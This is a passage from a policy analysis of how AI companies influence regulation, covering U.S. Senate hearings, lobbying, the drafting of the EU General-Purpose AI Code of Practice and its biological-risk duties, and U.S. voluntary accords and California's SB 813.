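In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for agenda-setting in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She coded about 15 hours of testimony for recurring ideas and found three that executives and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies developing it uphold American values. In her best example, which concerns the benefits, OpenAI's Sam Altman said at the first hearing that future tools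 might help with climate change and cancer, but that current ones could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.

Her other pairings are less convincing because the senators spoke first. Senator Cory Booker used the image of a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle at the first hearing, and NVIDIA's William Dally used it at the third. Senator Chris Coons voiced his concern about Chinese AI at the first hearing, but Rijul Gupta, an executive whose warning against Chinese-style regulation she presents as leading up to it, testified at the fifth. The senators may have held these views already, or heard them in earlier meetings with lobbyists.

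Leach also probably overstates how far industry dominated the witness list. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen, yet she reports that 21 people testified. Her appendix shows that eight of the 21 worked only in the technology industry, three combined industry work with academia or research, and two had left the industry. The rest were mostly professors and media representatives.

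The idea that nobody can stop AI matters for policy, wherever the senators got it. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, although two witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for one. Officials who think a technology is unstoppable will not ask whether to stop any part of it, so companies do not have to argue against stopping it. The risk assessment that INHR suggests before anyone develops a biological model makes sense only if a government is willing to block that development.

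### Using safety work as an argument against rules

Real safety work can also help a company argue against binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this works with evaluations. Developers publish voluntary policies built around capability thresholds and present the tests behind them as rigorous, but when legislators consider binding rules, they point out that the science of testing is young. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 about a California bill that the immaturity of testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then becomes the priority, some of it paid for by the companies, and the voluntary policies stay in place in the meantime.

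The two claims are compatible, however, because a company can have a test that is good enough to act on even if nobody has agreed on a version to write into law. GovAI, which is not a developer, also found no agreed way to judge safeguards against biological misuse. Yew and Judge want officials to consider a company's incentives as well as whether its safety measures work, but they do not say that the tests are useless. An official who hears that the science is too young could ask the company what evidence would be enough and when it expects to have it, which a company that only wants delay would struggle to answer.

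A company that accepts voluntary tests may not accept compulsory ones. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, large parts of the technology industry fought a California bill that would have imposed only basic documentation and review on a narrow class of advanced models.

Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in arguments for open release. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final Act exempts many open-source systems. The exemption is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's test. Google got much of what it asked for, but universities and non-profit developers benefit too, and the public may have gained from their research. Whether open release serves the public as well as the companies will also be a question for biological models, since INHR raises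 the possibility of limiting their release.

### Controlling information

Well-resourced participants can gain an advantage in rule-making by submitting so much technical material, all of which officials have to read, that other groups cannot keep up. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner named this "information capture" in 2010. There is little sign of it so far in AI. It came up in only one of the 17 interviews, and Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters.

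Experts in nine interviews discussed the opposite tactic, withholding information. Their examples included OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies that would not say what data they had trained on. Some companies also publicise their responsible practices selectively, which can make intervention seem unnecessary to officials. Withholding is harder for an agency to notice than flooding, because officials can see a pile of documents but may not know that a withheld test report exists.

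Companies can use biosecurity as a plausible excuse for withholding information. A developer that refuses to release the details of an alarming test may be protecting the public, its next launch, or both, and outsiders cannot tell which. An agency could tell if some of its own staff had the clearance and training to read the test report.

Companies can also keep a discussion so technical that nobody else can follow it. One interviewee compared this to arguing with an army about its own strategy, since the army has all the statistics and can always produce more. This is a problem for officials who sensibly ask companies for test results and make the value judgments themselves. If a meeting covers only test results, the people who would bear the risk have nothing to contribute, and the value judgment may be made unnoticed as part of a technical choice, such as how many times a safeguard can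 fail before it counts as broken.

### Funding research and hiring officials

A company can give grants, advisory board posts or access to its computers to researchers who already agree with it, and officials will then hear from those researchers more often. Even critics of the industry often have ties to it. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of such critics at an AI ethics conference who had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

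Older industries used research funding more directly to influence rules. When American regulators proposed closer scrutiny of chicken companies' power over farmers, trade groups funded research that put the cost of the rules at more than $1 billion over five years, according to Yew and Judge. In AI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers for work such as evaluating frontier models.

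Industry funding can support good research. The developers' industry body helped fund the laboratory trial with beginners, whose design made it hard to bias the result. But a funder that never interferes with results can still choose which questions researchers study, and developers have little reason to pay for a study of how cheaply they could comply with a stricter law.

People also move between government and industry, a pattern known as the revolving door. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Two interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official with a record of criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the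 company.

The interviewees disagreed about how much it matters that officials can later take jobs in industry. Some expected the problem to grow once rules existed, because the people who had drafted them would be very valuable to companies. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts who had no ties to the industry and would not want a job in it later. Biosecurity probably has the same problem, since a government would need people who understand both pathogens and AI models, and there can't be many of them. A long ban on industry jobs after government service would reduce the conflict of interest but might leave the government posts empty.

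Companies also sometimes pay for technical posts inside government. One interviewee thought that more expertise in congressional offices made "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. Whether that counts as influence or education depends on whether the extreme rules would have been good ones.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

A large company may also want a strict rule. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that some large companies would like the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to catch up while they spend nothing extra. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms in this way, and he prefers to rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. That approach is poorly suited to a pandemic, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and the person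 responsible could not pay them.

Ball describes how regulation could create barriers for small firms without anyone planning it. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many more in a few years as the technology improves, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. He does not think technology companies seek such barriers, and says they have rarely lobbied for them in recent decades. Two of Wei's interviewees gave further reasons for doubt. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into a commercial success worth protecting. That was a fair point in early 2024 but is weaker now. The other said that a regulatory barrier hardly matters when training a model costs a billion dollars.

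This last reason does not apply to biological models, which can cost far less to train. Suppose a law required $2 million of biosecurity tests for every model. This would add 0.2% to the costs of a frontier developer that had spent $1 billion on training, but it would triple the costs of a university laboratory that had trained a protein model for $1 million. The frontier developer could sincerely support the law and still end up with fewer competitors.

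The expense is a reason for officials to hear from small developers before they set the requirement, and to apply it only to models with capabilities of concern. It would not prove the law wrong, since a cheap model can be dangerous.

### What studies of American rules have found

Most of this evidence concerns attempts at influence. Political scientists have tried to measure the results in American rule-making, where an agency must consider public comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. Tran and colleagues recount that early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. In 2006, however, Jason and Susan Yackee reported a bias toward business. Related work found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence over final rules.

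A more recent study by Love covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time, when an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to create a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

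The two findings can both be true, because businesses may win most of the changes that agencies make in response to comments even if agencies make few such changes. The remaining third is also not a measure of influence, because an agency may cite a comment in support of a change it had already planned. To establish capture, a researcher would also have to show that the changes were bad for the public.

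These studies could also understate the risk of INHR's proposal, because they examine comments, which arrive after an agency has drafted a rule. INHR would bring companies into the "analysis and deliberations", when officials may still be deciding what the problem is and whether they need a rule. Agenda-setting has most of its effect at that earlier stage.

### Would it help to keep companies out?

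Ball accepts that regulated firms often influence their regulators, and that this need not involve corruption. Officials who regularly meet a company's engineers, and know less than they do, find it hard not to defer to them. But he thinks people worry too much about the AI industry's influence in particular. AI also threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single regulator for all frontier AI would give all of them a place to lobby. Lawyers, for instance, might press for a rule that a licensed lawyer must review any legal advice from a model. Ball considers these political disputes that a legislature should settle in the open.

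The argument is strong against a regulator with power over everything AI does, but weaker against a narrow rule on biological misuse, in which lawyers and broadcasters have little at stake. Other interests would still try to influence such a rule, including sellers of screening software and medical countermeasures, who gain when a government takes the threat seriously. Officials should therefore ask a biosecurity firm about its finances just as they would ask a developer.

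Ball proposes letting several private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He includes safeguards against a race to the lowest standard, but the bodies would still have to attract developers to survive. Yew and Judge cite the credit rating agencies, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to rate those bonds highly. Competition among certifiers might reduce the influence of lawyers and teachers but increase that of developers.

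A more practical objection to excluding companies is that they would still lobby in private. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and an interviewee told Wei and colleagues that members of Congress feel obliged to meet them. The researchers also note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. On this view, a formal role at least puts a company's position in writing, where rivals and critics can answer it.

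That argument would be stronger if a formal role replaced private meetings, but companies can easily have both. The EU has formal consultations, yet 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry, according to another of Wei's interviewees. A government that gave companies a seat would therefore also need to require them and its own officials to disclose their other contacts under the same rule. Most of the interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough to curb industry influence. But it would supply some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for, because outsiders could compare what a company said in private with later changes to the text of the rules.

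## What happened when the European Union wrote its code with the developers in the room?

The European Union has run the fullest test so far of what INHR recommends. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. The duties are broad, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice that spells out how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025 and arranged for developers to meet the drafters separately throughout.

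The part of the Code that matters for biosecurity covers only models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

### How the drafting worked

Thirteen independent experts, not companies, wrote the text. The Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical measures against risks, and governance inside companies. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, one of the two Senate witnesses who had called for a pause in AI development, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

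Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online. In each round the experts issued a draft, took comments and revised it. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and the chairs presented their work to the member states and to a group in the European Parliament. The three drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

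Providers also had their own workshops because, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the Code is mainly addressed to them. The first was held on 23 October 2024, so providers could talk to the drafters three weeks before the first draft. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to all the other participants.

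### Who could talk to the drafters

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process while it was still going on. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. Both groups oppose corporate influence on policy, and some of their sources spoke anonymously. The investigation is therefore best read as one side's case, but some of its main findings are specific enough to check.

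The investigators found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. A list of those invited to the provider workshops included 15 American companies, nearly half of those listed, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. They submitted questions through an online tool beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves during the meetings. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes fell before they had seen the document under discussion.

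The European Commission describes the same meetings as a chance to give verbal feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts could be accurate, since only the few participants with speaking slots would have had that chance.

Sources also told the investigators that the minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants. If so, this was probably the most damaging failure, and it would have been the easiest to avoid. Even high-level minutes without names, though a poor substitute for attending, would have shown the other participants which objections needed an answer.

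Civil society organisations got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Many of these organisations had one or two people following the whole process. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that Reporters Without Borders walked out, complaining of industry's "exorbitant weight". Others stayed because they feared the text would weaken without them.

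Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right by headcount, since providers made up only about one in twelve of the organisations. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, even described the working groups as led by members of civil society. But the participants did not vote on the text, so their numbers mattered less than their time with the people writing it, and providers had much more of that time.

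Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for providers. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy group that INHR later listed as an endorser, offered a better defence. He said the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, so including it while giving providers direct access "could be seen as a compromise". Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier.

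The imbalance may have grown toward the end. In an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting drew to a close. The American government also pressed for a lighter text. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code that spring.

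### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office had help with the drafting process from two consultancies, Wavestone of France and Intellera of Italy, and from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft had selected Wavestone to help French firms adopt its Copilot assistant and gave it a partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the paying corporate members of CEPS.

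Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising is the most sensitive task, because whoever condenses hundreds of submissions influences which points the drafters notice. The investigation does not show that anyone slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

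In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that they argued the Commission's own tender rules excluded firms with conflicting interests. There was a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before it hired the asset manager BlackRock for a study of banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman has ruled on the complaint about the Code.

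### Two changes of wording

The investigators' main evidence of influence on the text is two changes between the second and third drafts. One concerned large-scale discrimination. The first draft listed it among six systemic risks, next to biological and other weapons, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The second draft still required providers to assess it, but added a weaker category of risks that they need only consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for discrimination to move to the weaker category, and the third draft made that change.

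The other change concerned copyright. Under the second draft, providers would have had to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Under the third draft, providers only had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about such datasets.

Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings before the final text appeared, and that text does not simply confirm the trend:

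| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Datasets from third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Providers must assess it | Due diligence on copyright |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of optional risks | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not one of the four risks that providers must always assess, but an example they must draw on when looking for others | No separate measure |

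The drafters partly reversed course on discrimination. Under the final safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must list possible systemic risks, and they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

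The changes to the copyright chapter favored the companies even more. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, lists five measures for providers in the final version: keeping a copyright policy, collecting only lawfully accessible material from the web, respecting copyright owners' reservations there, limiting infringing output, and taking complaints. None deals specifically with datasets from third parties.

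### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The papers show what Google and Microsoft wanted, and the shared wording suggests that they coordinated. The third draft then included much of what they wanted. This evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because it does not show that the drafters made the changes in response to the companies, or that the public interest called for the older text.

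The change on discrimination has a plausible legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, this covers help with a biological weapon but not large-scale discrimination, because even a fairly old model can discriminate when it sorts job applications. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by CDT, a digital rights organisation that opposed the change, attributes it to this narrow reading. CDT thinks the reading is wrong because the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

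The lobbying and legal explanations overlap, however. The companies had argued that the drafts went beyond the Act, and they may have persuaded the drafters to read the Act narrowly. The drafters may also have reached that reading on their own, since they had warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that nothing in it was permanent. An outsider would need the drafters' notes or the minutes of the provider workshops to distinguish between these possibilities.

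The copyright changes look more like a response to pressure. A source at an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The drafters also had a reason to give way whatever they thought of the arguments, because they needed the main developers to sign, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes.

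The companies did not get everything they wanted. They resisted outside evaluation, but the final text generally requires it. Critics of the third draft may also have had some influence, since discrimination was partly restored as a risk after civil society and members of the European Parliament protested. The evidence for their influence is no better than the evidence for the companies', because both rest on a change that followed a demand.

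The wider claim that the drafts went beyond the Act is difficult to settle. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Commission's position that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. But any code that turns a general duty into particular steps will contain things the law does not mention. The final text, for instance, gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. A company and the Commission can disagree about whether that adds to the Act or explains what a proper evaluation involves.

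### Who signed, and what they gained

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities. This suggests that safety was not the main obstacle, at least for xAI.

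Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission, but not immunity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says adherence creates a presumption that a provider complies with the Act, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), says there is no such presumption. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supports the law firm's reading, since signatories acknowledge in it that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

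A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. The Commission also uses the Code as a guide when it assesses these alternatives. The threat not to sign was therefore much weaker than it would have been without the Act, because refusing is less convenient for a company and does not free it from the law.

When the chairs wrote the safety chapter, they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. With so few, a single refusal leaves a noticeable gap. If Meta had been the only one of ten providers to refuse, the AI Office would have lacked a standard report from a tenth of the companies it was meant to watch.

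### What the Code requires on biological risk

Every draft of the code included biological risk among the risks that signatories must assess. In the final text, it falls under the first of four such risks. The other three are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The wording covers both making biological weapons much easier to obtain and greatly increasing the harm they could do.

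Before release, a signatory has to work out how someone might misuse the model, test it, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. Testers must try as hard as likely misusers would to get dangerous help from the model. Where appropriate, they must have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The signatory then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The table shows the main duties and how much each one leaves open.

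| Step | What signatories must do | What they largely decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run evaluations that are at least state of the art | Which tests to run, and what to compare the results with |
| Thresholds | Define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| Release | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | What counts as acceptable, and how wide the margin is |
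| Outside evaluation | Bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Whom to choose |
| Reporting | Give the AI Office all the relevant results and at least five random samples from each evaluation | How to present the results |

These duties give the AI Office much of the information a government would struggle to get from meetings. The Code requires signatories to run tests as well as report the results, so they cannot avoid bad results by testing less. The random samples make it harder to hide a badly run evaluation behind a summary score. If a model is involved in someone's death, the signatory must normally send an initial report within ten days of learning of the model's role.

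The Code also protects outsiders who study a model after its release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. They may delay it longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would itself add to the danger, and this exception could apply quite often to findings about biological weapons.

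A provider can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It must show that the new model scores no more than trivially higher on suitable benchmarks and that it foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm. A provider can also release a model without outside evaluation if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. Providers may be tempted to use this second exception because qualified biosecurity testers are scarce, but they would then have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

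Models built for biology may fall outside all of these duties. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find the Act ambiguous about ESM3, a model trained on proteins, and argue that its provider should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. The ambiguity arises partly because the Commission's guidelines on which models count as general-purpose refer to models that generate language. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the AI Office clarify that protein sequences qualify. Corporate Europe Observatory names eleven of the companies on the workshop list, and none is primarily a biotechnology firm. If the AI Office extended the duties to ESM3, its provider would be covered by a text written mostly with chatbots in mind.

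### How much room developers have

One developer might set its threshold at the point where a model doubles a beginner's chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks, while another might set it where a model outscores virologists on a written exam. Both thresholds are measurable and concern capability, so both could satisfy the Code. Even with full and honest reports from both developers, the AI Office would not know which model was more dangerous.

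*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 GovAI report, describes something close to this. It finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks and communicate them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and report formats all differ, which makes the results hard to compare.

GovAI sees two further problems. Evaluations mostly cover the standard public version of a model, and developers pay less consistent attention to trusted access. It is also hard to see how providers monitor biological risk and respond to new findings before and after release. A developer could have an excellent test report at launch but no clear plan for responding if a user gets around the filters a month later.

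The report makes nine recommendations. GovAI's priorities include testing trusted-access versions, reporting how well safeguards withstand attempts to break them, and standardizing reports of how much a model helps people with biological tasks. GovAI also wants each capability threshold tied to a named response. Providers now describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would need, so they can decide the details after a model reaches the tier.

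Some of this discretion comes from a choice the drafters made in early 2025. The second draft included preliminary performance indicators, which could have developed into common measures. The chairs dropped them from the third draft and tightened the reporting commitments instead, as they explain in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies may have welcomed this, since the paper in the German lobby register had called the second draft "overly prescriptive". But there was also a good scientific reason to drop the indicators. More than a year later, GovAI still found no agreed way to judge safeguards against biological misuse, so an indicator written in 2024 might have committed everyone to a bad test.

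Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation concentrates on discrimination and copyright, where rights groups and authors were ready to object, and does not discuss the indicators. There was no obvious group to object to the details of biological testing. A government worried about company influence on biosecurity rules should probably pay more attention to who decides how to measure biological risk than to whether that risk is on the list of duties, which hardly anyone disputes.

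The Code often limits this discretion by requiring developers to meet at least the "state of the art", but for frontier models, much of the state of the art comes from the developers' own laboratories. If all of them ran weak biological tests, a weak test could pass for the best available. The requirement for outside evaluators helps, but a standard format would help more, because the AI Office could then see when one company's results were out of line with the others'.

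### Enforcement and revision

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. Two months later, it is too early to know how the Commission will treat a provider whose biological evaluation is thin.

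Much will depend on whether the AI Office has enough people who can read the reports. When the Code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised its current staff but said urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

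The chairs also wanted the Code revised regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The July 2025 text appears to be the current one, because GovAI describes a revised Code as something the AI Office could still produce, and notes that some of its recommendations depend on further action by the office.

A dispute about energy reporting has shown that the Code could be hard to correct. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code sometimes excuses providers from keeping energy records that the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify that position.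 If the Commission is right, to deal with a weak clause on biological testing it would have to reject the whole Code, issue guidance around the clause, or reopen the drafting with the developers again taking part.

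## What part have companies played in American rules for frontier AI?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's drafting process. American companies take part mainly by signing voluntary agreements with the White House and lobbying Congress and the states, and occasionally they sue. These routes may give companies as much influence as helping to draft the rules would, but outsiders find it harder to tell who asked for what.

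### A private rulebook and a public pledge

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to clarify how the government would treat such models. The administration then kept its rulebook private, and smaller AI companies objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump on 9 September to ask for its release. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that the framework "must be public" and that the government should develop it transparently.

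This secrecy is a worse problem than outsiders faced in Brussels, where they had little time with the drafters but could read and criticize three drafts. A biosecurity researcher who cannot see the American rulebook cannot tell whether it covers biological misuse at all.

The administration's next agreement with the companies was public. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

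The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for biosecurity, chemical and cybersecurity threats, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
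- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The accord is not enforceable. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. Trump called it "morally binding". The text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

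Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. This goes well beyond the "analysis and deliberations" that INHR recommends, because the companies write the rules and the state only signs them. It also leaves an auditor little to check. An auditor can confirm that a company's biosecurity controls work as the company intended, but a company that intended only to block the crudest requests for help with a pathogen will pass.

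Meta signed the Accord after refusing to sign the EU's Code, and xAI signed it after accepting only one chapter of the Code. Microsoft signed the Code but not the Accord. Companies have many reasons for such choices, but the Accord does commit them to less than the Code. It doesn't cover copyright, the subject companies resisted most in Brussels, and it isn't backed by law.

President Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The new Accord adds some deadlines. Officials met the six companies again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will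 aim" to have their board committees meet. The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the standards are due.

Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it must consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. That list is broader than the one for the August meeting, but it does not mention biotechnology companies or biosecurity experts, although some might be consulted as part of another group.

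Standards that companies set among themselves carry a legal risk too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. If two developers privately agree to spend a month on biosecurity tests before each launch, they have agreed to delay their products, and a court could see them as a cartel. They would not need the agreement if a statute required the tests, which gives companies a legitimate reason to prefer a law to a pledge.

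### How California's audit bill changed

Legislatures leave a better record than the White House because they publish successive versions of a bill and the letters for and against it. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is a useful case because it changed almost completely in eighteen months.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's plan for private certifiers, including its protection from lawsuits. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version and the objections to it, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

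| Subject | March 2025 | September 2026 | Who had objected to the early text |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body in charge | The Attorney General, who must designate at least one certifier | The Government Operations Agency | California Chamber of Commerce, which wanted a body with technical expertise |
| Companies' part | No set role; the Attorney General weighs each certifier's independence from the industry | Working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, and AI safety experts | The Chamber and TechNet, a technology trade group |
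| Standards | Each certifier's own plan, which the Attorney General may not modify | The agency aligns its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable | TechNet, which wanted California to build on international standards |
| Lawsuits | A certificate is a defence against injury claims, except for intentional misconduct | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Consumer lawyers and civil society groups |
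| Dangerous abilities | Each plan must address biological, chemical, cyber and other severe risks | No list of risks | Nobody in the committee's analysis |

The companies' associations did well on the first three subjects. They had complained that the bill shut industry out, and the law now guarantees companies' engineers a place. California has thus enacted a modest version of what INHR recommends, with rival companies and safety experts in the same working groups. The agency must also report the groups' findings to the legislature, which makes the process less private than the workshops in Brussels.

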